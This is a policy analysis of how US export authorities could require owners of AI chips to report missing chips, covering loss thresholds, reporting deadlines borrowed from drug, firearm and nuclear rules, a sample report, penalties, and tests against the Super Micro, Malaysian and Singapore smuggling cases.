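BIS would need to decide how long chips can be unaccounted for before they count as missing. If 0.5 per cent of the roughly 6 million exported chips are down at any moment, a rule without a waiting period could require owners to report about 30,000 chips, most of which are still in their racks.

The IAEA plans its nuclear checks partly around how long it would take to turn diverted material into parts for a weapon. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A stolen chip needs no conversion and can be used as soon as someone installs it in another server, which is a reason to keep the waiting period short before a chip counts as missing.

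Fourteen days would probably give an honest owner enough time to trace shipments, contact repair workshops and recount the racks. The period should start with the first failed check. If it started when the owner finished investigating, a dishonest owner could avoid reporting the chips as missing by never closing the investigation.

### How many chips make a missing batch

The IAEA can base its nuclear thresholds on the amount of material needed for a bomb. There is no similar number of chips at which smuggling suddenly becomes dangerous, so BIS would have to weigh the harm from small losses against the work of investigating them.

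The table shows how five possible thresholds would apply to the cloud company if it counted its chips every month and always had 4,600 on its books.

| Threshold | Would the 64 chips count? | Most chips it could lose in a year without reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chip | Yes | 0 |
| 50 chips in one count | Yes | 588 |
| 100 chips in one count | No | 1,188 |
| 2 per cent of holdings (92 chips) in one count | No | 1,092 |
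| 50 chips in total over 12 months | Yes | 49 |

If owners had to report even one missing chip, smugglers would have no allowance to exploit, but many reports would be about lost paperwork. At Delta's rate, owners of 6 million chips would replace about 27,000 a year. If they lost the documents for 5 per cent of these, 1,350 chips would appear to be missing. If each were reported separately, BIS would receive almost as many reports a year as the 1,500 end-use checks it makes for all controlled goods.

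Owner attestation under the June amendment covers all of a company's chips, so it comes close to setting a threshold of one missing chip. A company with 200,000 chips will often have a few that it cannot find. BIS should let such a company list those chips as exceptions. Otherwise, the company may be tempted to alter its records to hide them before signing.

A percentage threshold is too lenient for large owners. At 2 per cent, a company with 200,000 chips could lose 3,999 without reporting them. A fixed number, such as 50 chips, is instead too lenient for small owners, since one with 200 chips could lose 49, almost a quarter of its stock.

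BIS could combine a fixed number with a percentage by setting the threshold at 50 chips or 5 per cent of an owner's holdings, whichever is lower, with a minimum of eight chips, the number in a typical server. An owner of 200 chips would then have to report a loss of ten or more.

As with a threshold for holdings, it would be better to measure the 50-chip threshold for missing chips in H100-equivalents. If a new chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, 20 missing chips of that type would be enough to require a report.

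### Adding up small losses

If a threshold applies separately to each count, owners can stay below it by smuggling chips in small batches. With a threshold of 50 chips a month, an owner could sell 49 every month. The IAEA calls this "protracted diversion" and calls the removal of a large amount at once "abrupt" diversion. The agency can add up the unexplained differences from several periods to see whether small losses are accumulating.

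BIS could require owners to keep a running total of the chips they lost over the past 12 months. An owner that lost 49 chips in January and 49 in February would then have to report in February. The total should also combine the losses of companies with the same real owner.

The IAEA's running total lets later gains cancel earlier losses. That would be a mistake for chips, because an owner that had sold 40 chips could buy 40 unregistered ones and bring its total back to zero. The total should fall only when the owner finds the same chips and uses their keys to confirm their identities.

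Honest mistakes also accumulate, but most owners should stay below the threshold of 50 chips. The cloud company would replace only about 21 chips a year at Delta's rate, so it would not reach 50 even if it lost every repair receipt. A company with 200,000 chips would replace about 900 a year, and could pass 50 by losing the documents for 6 per cent of them. Few companies are that large, so BIS could probably handle an extra report from each.

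These figures depend heavily on one small study of replacement rates and on guesses about how often owners lose documents. BIS could test the threshold in a few countries for six months and raise it if nearly all the reports turned out to result from bookkeeping errors.

Owners should still record losses too small to report. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that governments could require owners to register even fairly small holdings, because a registry would cost little to manage. A list of chips an owner can't account for would also cost little to keep, and inspectors could ask to see it.

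Chips should count as missing when there is clear evidence of theft or tampering, however few chips are involved. One dummy server with copied labels is stronger evidence of smuggling than 64 chips that have stopped responding.

If the cloud company's 64 chips were H100s, they would exceed the combined threshold and become a missing batch 14 days after the failed check, even if the company still believed the mistake was in its ledger.

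## Reporting a missing batch to BIS

Owners still have no general duty to report missing chips to BIS, and the bills and proposals so far give few details of how reporting would work. Under the U.S. House's June amendment, Commerce would have to ask the public who should report, how companies should share the information securely and how they should submit it before it could create the duty. Any detailed procedure is partly guesswork, but reporting rules for other dangerous goods are a useful guide.

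### What other agencies require

A drug wholesaler or pharmacy that discovers a theft or significant loss of controlled drugs must notify the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in writing within one business day and file a full account on a standard form within 45 days of the discovery. Licensed gun dealers report missing guns to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives under section 478.39a of the federal firearms regulations. Section 20.2201 of the NRC's regulations sets different deadlines for reporting large and small losses of radioactive material.

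| Goods | Losses that count | First notice | Full written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled drugs | Any theft, or a "significant" loss | One business day after discovery | 45 days after discovery |
| Firearms held by dealers | One firearm | 48 hours after discovery, by telephone, and a report to local police | A standard form, filed with the first notice |
| Radioactive material, large amounts | At least 1,000 times a listed quantity, if people could be exposed | Immediately, by telephone | 30 days after the call |
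| Radioactive material, smaller amounts | More than 10 times the listed quantity, if still missing | Within 30 days, by telephone | 30 days after the call |

DEA does not define a significant loss by a fixed number of pills. According to DEA's *What is a Significant Loss or Theft?*, companies should consider, among other things, whether the missing drugs are likely candidates for diversion. Foley & Lardner (2023), a law firm, says both "significant loss" and "discovery" remain vague. If a pharmacist finds a bottle missing on Monday and rules out a counting error on Thursday, either day could be the day of discovery. A rule for chips would avoid both problems if it set a fixed number of missing chips and started the reporting period at the first failed check.

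The full report on lost drugs had no clear deadline until DEA (2023) set one of 45 days in its final rule, after proposing 15 days in 2020. DEA kept the one-day deadline for the first notice. Frier Levitt's *The Critical Importance of Promptly Reporting Controlled Substance Loss or Theft*, a law firm's advice to pharmacies, explains that the quick notice lets DEA respond promptly and protects any later investigation.

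There is little good evidence on how many companies obey these rules. Foley & Lardner cite a DEA figure that companies filed 99.5 per cent of their loss forms electronically as of 2018, but this does not show how many losses companies did not report. An agency usually learns of an unreported loss only if an inspection or investigation uncovers it. Frier Levitt warn that companies can face civil penalties if they send the online form but not the separate written notice. BIS could prevent this mistake by using a single online form that the owner submits as the first notice and completes later.

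Pharmacies, gun dealers and users of radioactive material need a licence or registration to operate, and most are easy for American inspectors to visit. BIS could easily copy their reporting deadlines, but it has less power over foreign chip owners.

### Which event should trigger a report

Two of the three proposed triggers for a report come from the Chip Security Act. The U.S. Senate's first version uses "credible information" of diversion, while the June amendment uses a check's failure to rule out diversion to a country such as China.

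The broadest reporting duty would cover any loss, whatever the cause. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, July 2023) proposed that sellers register each chip with BIS and then report any second-hand sale and any chip that was destroyed or lost. This would cover a theft with no known connection to China. But a seller may never hear of such a theft, and CNAS's version in October 2023 placed the duty on owners instead.

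The cloud company's 64 missing chips show how much the choice matters. Suppose that on 27 March 2028 its staff in Johor switch off eight servers for a cooling repair, and someone steals the servers two nights later. The company finds that the chips are missing during its month-end count on 31 March and cannot explain why. On 2 May, a distributor in Singapore tells the company that one of the serial numbers has appeared in an online listing in Shenzhen. The table assumes that BIS gives owners 14 days to investigate a failed check and requires a report when 50 or more chips are missing.

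| Trigger | When the company would have to report |
|---|---|
| Credible information of diversion | After 2 May, when it hears about the listing |
| Failure to confirm, if BIS has approved half-yearly audits | After 14 July, two weeks after the audit on 30 June |
| Failure to confirm, if BIS has approved daily timed signals | After 10 April, two weeks after the servers stop replying |
| Any unexplained loss | After 14 April, two weeks after the count |

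Under the credible-information trigger, BIS might argue that the company should have reported earlier, because an empty rack is good evidence that the chips are not where they should be. The company could reply that it knew only that it could not find the chips. It might also have no duty to report, since the first bill covered only holders of export authorizations.

Under the failure-to-confirm trigger, the reporting dates differ by more than three months depending on how the company checks its chips. With half-yearly audits, the company could know about the loss in March and lawfully wait until July to report it. With daily signals, BIS would learn of the loss sooner but would also receive reports about chips that had never left. If there had been no theft and the cooling repair had lasted three weeks, the signals would still have failed, even though the servers were in place and could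 be checked in person.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which criticises the Act, warns that BIS may not be able to interpret even accurate location data without more context. The same is true of missing data. The owner can usually provide that context by sending someone to look for the chips, and should do so before reporting.

Any unexplained loss is therefore the best main trigger for a report. BIS should also require owners to report credible information of theft, tampering or diversion at once, even if only one chip is involved. The June amendment mentions only failures to confirm, but Commerce could get much the same result by approving monthly counts as a method of checking, because a shortfall would then be a failure to confirm.

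### From discovery to closure

The following procedure is an illustration. It takes its deadlines mainly from the rules for drugs and radioactive material.

| Step | Deadline | Date for the 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| The owner finds a shortfall and starts investigating | Day 0 | 31 March |
| The chips become a missing batch | 14 days after the failed check | 14 April |
| The owner sends BIS a first notice | The next business day | 17 April |
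| The owner sends a full report | 30 days after the first notice | 17 May |
| The owner reports important new facts | One business day after learning them | 3 May, for the Shenzhen listing |
| BIS closes the case | When it has an explanation for every chip, or has stopped looking | Open |

The owner should file the report because it has the ledger. If another company operates the chips, under a lease, for example, that company should have to tell the owner about a shortfall within a day or two. The 14 days should start at the operator's failed check; otherwise, the two companies could gain time by passing messages slowly.

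Chips lost in transit need a separate rule, because the buyer and seller may each say the other was responsible. Drug suppliers must report losses in transit, and gun dealers must report guns that disappear on the way to a customer. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, BIS's guidelines for approved data centres under the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, instead made the buyer responsible for tracking chips in transit. The drug rule suits chips better, because a seller that keeps chips on its books until the buyer confirms the serial numbers will be the first to know that a delivery is short.

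The first notice should be short enough to write in an hour. It needs to include a contact, the site, the chips' model and serial numbers, when someone last confirmed the chips' location, and whether the owner has called the police. The owner should not have to explain why the chips are missing, because it might then guess or delay the notice until it knew.

Sometimes the chips will turn up after the company reports them missing. Suppose it finds 56 of the 64 in Penang on 20 April, in servers that staff moved without recording the move. The eight still missing are below the threshold of 50, but the company should not be able to withdraw the report, because those eight may have been stolen during the search. It should correct the report instead, and BIS should keep the case open until the company has explained what happened to the eight.

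The company should also use the keys in the 56 chips to prove that they are the ones it reported.

Even if all 64 chips turned up, the company should still have to file the full report. Companies must likewise submit the DEA's form for lost or stolen drugs even if they recover them, according to Relias Media's *DEA Rule Changes for Reporting Lost or Stolen Drugs*. A company that "finds" a missing batch every few months either keeps poor records or has something to hide, and BIS would not notice the pattern if each report were dropped when the chips came back.

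BIS should close a case as found, destroyed, recovered or unexplained. It should keep the serial numbers of chips in unexplained cases on its list, so that it can reopen a case if one of the chips appears later.

### A sample report

The table shows what the full report might contain on 17 May. All the entries are invented. The last column shows whether each field comes from a bill or proposal, comes from an existing rule for other goods, or is an illustration.

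| Field | Entry | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 64 Nvidia H100s, C-18801 to C-18864, in servers S-2401 to S-2408 | Proposal: CNAS's 2025 draft notice includes serial numbers |
| Approved site and end user | Johor, hall 2; the cloud company itself | Bill: the June amendment includes both in BIS's central record |
| Authorization | Licence L-1182, for 1,024 chips | Illustration |
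| Last confirmed place and time | Staff scanned the chips on 29 February at 15:40. The servers were last active on the company's network on 27 March at 22:05 | Illustration |
| Custody chain | Server builder, then a distributor in Singapore, then the cloud company, which received the chips on 3 June 2027. No later transfer | Illustration |
| Checks already made | The Penang site, the repair workshop and the recycler have none of the chips. A second team repeated the count on 5 April | Existing rule: the NRC requires an account of efforts to recover the material |
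| Suspected cause | Theft. On 24 April staff found footage of a contractor's van leaving at 02:20 on 29 March with crates that are not in the door log | Existing rule: the NRC requires the circumstances of the loss |
| Tampering | None found on the remaining chips | Bill: the June amendment covers evidence of tampering |
| Signs of diversion | C-18822 appeared in an online listing in Shenzhen, according to the distributor on 2 May | Bill: the first version covered credible information of diversion |
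| Evidence preserved | Door logs, footage from 27 to 31 March, the repair contract, network data and a copy of the ledger from 31 March | Illustration |
| Other reports | First notice to BIS, 17 April; Malaysian police, 24 April | Existing rule: gun dealers must also tell local police |
| Prevention | Guards now scan every server that leaves, including those under repair | Existing rule: the NRC requires steps to prevent another loss |

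The time of the last confirmation is one of the most useful fields. The two counts alone show only that the theft happened within a 31-day period. The network data shows that the servers were still running on 27 March, which narrows the period to four days and leaves investigators much less footage to watch.

In its report, the owner should separate what it knows from what it suspects. The footage shows a van and crates, but not what was inside them. If the report stated that the contractor had stolen the servers, BIS might not investigate the manager who arranged the repair.

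### Why an honest owner might stay silent

An owner that reports missing chips risks having BIS inspect its other sites and delay its next order. Its customers may also hear about the theft and wonder whether their data is safe.

Whether it is worth staying silent depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If reporting costs an owner C, the fine for silence is F and BIS discovers unreported losses with probability q, an owner that cares only about money will report if:

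C < q × F

Suppose that reporting would cost the company $200,000 in staff time and delayed orders. Epoch AI's rough guess is that a quarter of chip diversion is discovered. If BIS discovers the same share of unreported losses, the fine has to exceed $800,000 to outweigh the cost of reporting on average. If BIS instead gives every site a one-in-twelve chance of a visit each month, and a visit always reveals the loss, it will discover about 65 per cent of losses within a year. A fine of just over $300,000 would then be enough.

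The June amendment would treat a breach of its rules as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, which carries a maximum civil fine of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At $25,000 each, the 64 chips are worth $1.6 million, so the fine could reach $3.2 million. But it is unclear whether failing to report a theft involves a "transaction". If it does not, the maximum would be the inflation-adjusted $300,000, and BIS would need frequent inspections to deter owners from concealing thefts.

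Supplement No. 10 allowed BIS to revoke an approved data centre's status and deny it chips or export licences, a more useful threat against foreign owners that a fine would not deter.

BIS could also reduce the legal risk of reporting by promising not to penalize an owner for losing chips if the owner reports on time, has kept a proper ledger and had no part in the diversion. It should also state that a mandatory report can earn the same leniency as a voluntary self-disclosure. Otherwise, a company's lawyers might worry that the company would lose its chance of a lighter penalty by obeying the rule.

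The promise should not cover diversion itself, or smugglers would sell chips and report them as stolen. BIS also should not automatically let an owner replace lost chips. It should inspect a company that reports a second large theft within a year, even if the company filed promptly.

The June amendment would apply section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, which generally keeps information that companies submit under reporting requirements confidential unless Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This should reassure owners that rivals cannot get their reports simply by requesting them. BIS would still need to share some details with police in the owner's country, and it could publish totals by region without naming companies.

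A duty to report missing chips would make smugglers easier to punish, even though they won't report their own crimes. BIS would need to show only that the owner had the chips, no longer has them, knew or should have known they were gone, and sent no notice. Proving illegal export is harder because BIS has to establish where the chips went and who sent them, often with evidence from several countries.

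### Reports from hosts and sellers

BIS could also hear about a smuggler from companies that have less reason to protect it. The data centre's guards may see servers leave at night, and the manufacturer may receive a repair request from Shenzhen for a chip it sold to Malaysia. Neither company knows whether the owner's ledger balances, so it would make no sense to require them to report a missing batch. They could report specific events instead:

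- A host would report if chips left the building without the owner's written permission, or if the owner asked it to change or delete a log.
- A seller or repair workshop would report if a chip turned up in a different country from the one in its records and the owner could not show that it had permission to move it.

Schneider and colleagues suggest modelling a reporting duty for cloud companies on the one for banks, which must report transactions that might signal a crime. This model would also suit data centre hosts. US law forbids banks from telling customers about these reports and protects banks from being sued for making them. A host would need both rules because the company it may have to report is also its customer.

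The distributor in Singapore should have told BIS directly about the Shenzhen listing for the 64 chips, instead of telling only the cloud company. If the cloud company had sold the chips itself, it would not have acted on the distributor's warning.

Independent reports from hosts could include many false alarms, because servers often leave data centres for repair and a nervous host might report every removal. BIS could limit this by exempting removals that have a matching repair order or shipping document. Fear of a penalty for every misjudgement could also deter some honest reports, so BIS should punish hosts only for ignoring clear signs of a loss or helping to hide one.

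The duty on hosts would not help where the owner runs its own data centre, because the guards would work for the owner under suspicion. Sellers and repair workshops would then be the main outside source of information, and they would learn something only if a chip broke, went on sale or needed an update. If a smuggler used the chips quietly and did its own repairs, sellers and workshops might never have anything to report.

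## How BIS would use the records and reports, tested on known smuggling cases

BIS has no published procedure for handling reports of missing chips, because owners have no general duty to file them. But it already has most of the powers it would need, and it has used several of them against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### From a report to an investigation

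In the earlier example, a cloud company reports 64 H100s missing from its data centre in Johor. BIS would first have to decide how urgent the report is, based on the number of chips, any evidence of theft or tampering, and the owner's earlier losses. When the first notice arrives on 17 April, the chips might still turn up in a repair workshop, so BIS could reasonably wait for the full report. But after one of the chips' serial numbers appears in a Shenzhen listing, BIS should start investigating immediately.

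Meanwhile, BIS could send the 64 serial numbers to Nvidia, server builders and repair workshops. If someone sent in one of the chips for repair, the workshop would recognise it and could tell BIS who the customer was. This would cost very little, and BIS could do it even with nobody free to investigate.

BIS would then compare the report with licences, export filings and other owners' records. It should also check earlier reports to see whether other losses involved the same distributor or contractor.

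Suppose two other Malaysian data centres have reported losses in the past year, and all three hired the same firm to repair their cooling. None of the owners could see this pattern, but BIS could, and it would have good reason to investigate the repair firm before the cloud company.

BIS already has the authority to check licences against invoices, export filings and shipping documents, but Avellar and Grunewald find it unclear how systematically it does so. They propose an online platform where companies would upload their documents and language models would do much of the reviewing. Such software should be good at catching mismatches, such as an invoice for 512 chips and an air waybill for only 448, but would be much less useful against a complete set of forged documents that match.

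BIS would next conduct an end-use check, in which an officer would count the remaining 4,536 chips in Johor, test the keys of a sample and study the door logs. BIS would also ask the distributor and the server builder who ordered the missing chips, who paid for them and who promised to use them. If the distributor had ignored obvious warning signs, BIS might also have a case against it.

BIS took similar steps with Megaspeed, though without a registry or a missing-batch report. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month. On 24 June, BIS made a "voluntary" post-shipment check with Megaspeed's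 then chief executive, Alice Huang, present, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

BIS put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist 17 months later. With a registry, officials would have had the serial numbers and declared sites before they contacted Nvidia, which might have saved some time early on. The registry probably would not have sped up the later legal and diplomatic decisions.

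If a company refuses a voluntary check, BIS can add it to the Unverified List, which names companies whose honesty BIS could not confirm. Sellers cannot use licence exceptions to supply these companies.

### What BIS can do to a company

BIS can restrict a company's purchases on much less evidence than prosecutors need for a conviction.

| Action | What officials have to show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
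| Temporary denial order | The order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation | The company may not take part in transactions under the EAR for up to 180 days, and BIS can renew the order |
| Entity List addition | A significant risk that the company will act against US national security or foreign policy | Sellers need a licence to supply it, and BIS usually refuses |
| Civil penalty | A violation, whether or not the company knew about it | Up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; BIS can also deny export privileges |
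| Criminal prosecution | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation |

The $374,474 limit is the $300,000 in the Export Control Reform Act after the inflation adjustment of January 2025.

A temporary denial order is the best emergency measure, because BIS can issue one without first hearing from the company. It would suit a case where an owner could not account for 500 chips and had another 2,000 on the way. The Entity List is better for a lasting restriction. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in November because of a "significant risk" of diversion, but did not state that any diversion had taken place. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which companies to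 add. Sellers now need a licence to supply the seven companies with anything subject to the EAR.

In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they did not have enough evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the suspected false declarations, but they gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed the day after the US blacklisting that the police were still investigating the company.

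A large unexplained loss would be useful evidence for adding a company to the Entity List, since it suggests a risk even if nobody can prove where the chips went. But if BIS listed companies that had promptly reported a theft, others would soon stop reporting. A listed company also keeps any chips it already has, and its owners can try to buy more through a new company.

BIS can impose very large fines when it can link them to a sale. CNAS noted that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. For a $120 million order, for example, the maximum is $240 million, more than BIS's 2025 budget. However, BIS was reportedly reluctant to fine companies without evidence that they knew of a violation. In December 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations if they failed to investigate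 strong signs of diversion.

### When the record itself is the offence

Section 764.2 of the EAR already prohibits false statements to BIS, whether made directly or through someone else. For example, a buyer can violate it by lying to a seller about the end user if the seller repeats the lie in a licence application. The section also prohibits failing to keep records or file reports that the EAR require.

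At present, most owners' ledgers are private documents. A false entry might deceive an insurer or a lender, but it does not break the EAR unless the owner uses it to mislead BIS or support an export document. If BIS required owners to keep ledgers and report from them, a false entry could be a violation as soon as the owner made it.

A false entry, like a missed report, would be easier to prove than smuggling. Some of the evidence of smuggling will be in China, where Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate. Evidence of a false report would be easier for BIS to get. If an owner certified on 30 June that 2,000 chips were in Johor, and an inspector found only 1,400 the next morning, BIS would only need to establish that the other 600 had not left overnight to prove the certification false.

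Each false report can be a separate violation. An owner that falsely claimed every month for a year to still have all its chips could face a fine of 12 × $374,474, or about $4.5 million, even if BIS could not link the reports to any transaction. Prosecutors could also charge a manager who knowingly lied to US officials, an offence that normally carries up to five years in prison.

The manager may claim to have made an honest mistake. That defence is plausible for a few wrong serial numbers, but not for a certificate that lists hundreds of chips in an empty hall. A bigger problem is that a foreign shell company may ignore the fine. BIS may then need help from prosecutors in a country where the company's managers live or have assets.

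### Three cases to test the duties on

No government has tried the three duties together, so any claim about how they would have affected past smuggling is an inference from what is known about each case. The evidence for the three cases below varies in quality.

| Case | Alleged size | Main evidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers | US indictment and a guilty plea | One guilty plea, one defendant who denies the charges and one who has not appeared in court |
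| Malaysian data centre | 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million | Press reports | Unproved in court |
| Singapore | $390 million of servers | Police statements and charges | Charges against five people and six companies |

These tests assume that BIS had required owners to enrol each chip in location checks that use timed signals within 30 days of delivery, and then to check it daily. Owners would have had 14 days to investigate a failed check, and would have had to file a report if 50 or more chips were missing. Sellers would have sent BIS the serial number of every chip they delivered and stayed responsible for the chips until the buyer confirmed receipt.

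### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the men had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pretend to be the end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

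At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If the servers cost $50,000 per chip, the price implied by the Malaysian order, they held about 10,000 chips.

The group allegedly hid the diversion by putting thousands of non-working replicas where the servers were supposed to be. Super Micro's auditors inspected some of the replicas in August 2025. The group then used some of the same replicas for an inspection by the Commerce Department. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the group staged the replicas for that inspection in December and that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer.

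Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial should begin in March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Sun's plea establishes that a conspiracy existed, but a court still has to decide whether Liaw took part. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

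The table shows what different checks might have revealed about the servers that left in April and May 2025.

| Check | Likely result | When BIS could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership record listing only deliveries | Everything appears to be in order | Never |
| Ownership record that includes installation | Thousands of new chips have spent a month in storage | Mid-June 2025 |
| Timed signals | The chips have never replied | End of June 2025 |
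| Inspection of labels only | The servers appear to be present | Never, unless the inspector recognised a replica |
| Inspection that tests the chips' keys | The equipment does not work | On the day of the visit |
| Short-notice recall | The owner cannot produce most of the chips | A few days after the request |

The storage record might have given BIS the first warning. AI servers lose value quickly, so BIS would have had reason to ask why a company was leaving half a billion dollars' worth in a warehouse. The company could have falsely recorded the servers as installed, but the lack of timed replies would have contradicted that record.

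The end-of-June alarm also depends on who receives the results. The owner would have been unlikely to report itself, so the operator of the landmark servers would have had to compare the seller's list with the enrolled chips and tell BIS which listed chips had not been enrolled. An alarm at the end of June would have come about six weeks before Super Micro's August audit and at least five months before the Commerce inspection.

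By then, however, the $510 million worth of servers would already have been in China. The main benefit would have been an alarm after the first diverted delivery, which might have stopped later orders. It is unclear how much of the $2.5 billion this would have stopped, because the Justice Department does not give the date of each shipment.

Today's location technology would also have covered only some of the chips. According to the indictment, the restricted chips included B200s, H100s and H200s. Nvidia's location software supports the necessary attestation only for the B200 and newer models, so BIS would have had to rely on inspectors for the H100s and H200s.

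The insiders are a harder problem. Liaw was a senior vice-president and board member at the company that sold the servers, and prosecutors say he helped deceive its compliance team. If BIS had let the exporter run the checks and summarise the results, someone in his position might have influenced what BIS saw. The raw results should therefore go straight to BIS or an independent landmark operator.

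A smaller scheme could have gone undetected for much longer. If the Southeast Asian company had installed 95 per cent of its servers and diverted the rest, it would have looked like a genuine cloud provider, and BIS might have accepted the excuse that a few hundred unresponsive chips were waiting for repairs. To test that excuse, BIS would have had to make someone check in person.

### The 2,400 chips in Malaysia

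A smuggler reportedly handled an order for servers containing 2,400 H100s for a customer in China. That would be 300 servers if each held eight chips. They reportedly spent some time in a rented Malaysian data centre before they were moved elsewhere.

This case is harder for inspectors than the Super Micro one because the chips in the data centre were apparently real. An inspector who tested every chip's key would have found nothing wrong. The owner's ledger would have been accurate, and the chips' replies to timed signals would have placed them in the right country.

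Only a later check could have revealed the problem, so the delay would have depended on how often BIS or the owner checked the chips:

- With daily timed signals, the chips would have become a missing batch about two weeks after they left.
- With a one-in-twelve chance of an inspection each month, BIS would have had a 50 per cent chance of visiting within eight months.
- With yearly inspections, it could have taken almost a year, by which time the company might no longer have existed.

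The data centre's operator could have noticed the move on the same day. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so 300 of them weigh about 39 tonnes. At full power they would have drawn around 3 megawatts, and the operator would have seen that demand disappear. If operators had been required to report unexplained removals, BIS would have received its earliest warning this way, provided the operator was not part of the scheme.

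Even a same-day report might have come too late to stop the shipment. Malaysian customs would have had to find the right trucks or containers within hours, and BIS itself has no power to stop them. BIS could more easily have investigated the seller and blocked the smuggler's next order, if the smuggler needed another.

Sellers could reduce this risk by delivering a large first order in stages. A new customer might receive 300 chips, pass unannounced checks for three months and then receive the other 2,100. That would inconvenience an honest start-up, but it would limit the first loss to an eighth of the order.

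### The Singapore servers

The Singapore investigation began with an anonymous tip, not a report from an owner or a request from the United States. At a press conference in March 2025, the home affairs minister said investigators had traced the servers to Malaysia but did not know whether they had gone further. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) records him saying, "we have no visibility beyond our borders".

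Prosecutors have therefore based their case on what the buyers allegedly told their suppliers. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three officers of the Aperia group allegedly lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by saying that an Aperia company would be the end user. The controller of another company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that the company would keep its servers and lease them out.

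Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a criminal export violation in the United States. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors do not need to prove that the servers reached China. Singapore's police could also act against local assets, which BIS cannot do. They seized about S$1 million in bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

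In November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person over 917 servers that two companies had allegedly acquired from Aperia International in 41 transactions, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports. Ownership records would have been most useful for these alleged resales, because a record of the first one would have contradicted Aperia's claim to be the end user.

CNAS's proposed notice for sales of more than 100 controlled items in three months might have been enough to reveal Aperia's sales of the 917 servers. If those sales were spread evenly over the 16 months of the alleged fraud, Aperia would have sold about 57 servers a month and passed the limit in December 2023, though the true dates may differ. Its notice would then have been due by the end of January 2024, more than a year before police raided the companies.

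Someone who lied to Dell about the end user might also not have notified BIS of the sale. BIS's records would then still have listed Aperia as responsible for the servers, and Aperia would have had to produce them at its next check. Alternatively, both sides could have confirmed the sale but given a false Malaysian address. The record would then have shown an unexpected change of owner, but BIS would have needed to check the address to discover more.

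A registry would also have helped the police. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Super Micro gave the police only limited cooperation, and US authorities have provided little information about the company despite repeated requests since July 2025. If BIS had held the servers' serial numbers, sellers and declared sites in a database, it could have shared them without waiting for Super Micro, though it would still have had to decide that sharing them was in the US national interest.

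### Whether BIS has the staff to follow up

Someone has to act on every alarm in these cases. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had six export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia, and that as of May 2024 it had only two in-house Mandarin speakers. BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms over several years, even though the government had given it the AI chip controls and new restrictions on Russia to enforce.

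The extra work might be manageable if BIS kept false alarms low. Suppose owners filed 300 missing-batch reports a year and each took an investigator two weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, BIS would need about 13 more investigators. At $300,000 each, the figure CNAS used for its recall programme, they would cost $3.9 million, or 2 per cent of the $191 million available to BIS in 2025.

Site visits would be the main constraint. If 60 of the 300 reports required a trip to a data centre in Southeast Asia, the one officer who covers that region and Australasia would have to make more than one extra visit a week. BIS would need outside auditors or more officers there. The ten new employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate would not meet this need.

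If false alarms pushed the number of reports to 3,000 a year, BIS would need about 130 investigators, at a cost of $39 million. It would probably ignore most of the reports, and smugglers would have less to fear from failing to file a report or filing a false one. This is another reason to begin with a trial in a few countries.

BIS would need to match serial numbers across sellers, owners and repair workshops, and to link companies controlled by the same party. Better software would reduce this work but could take longer to provide than new staff. Avellar and Grunewald note that outdated technology already hampers BIS's verification methods.

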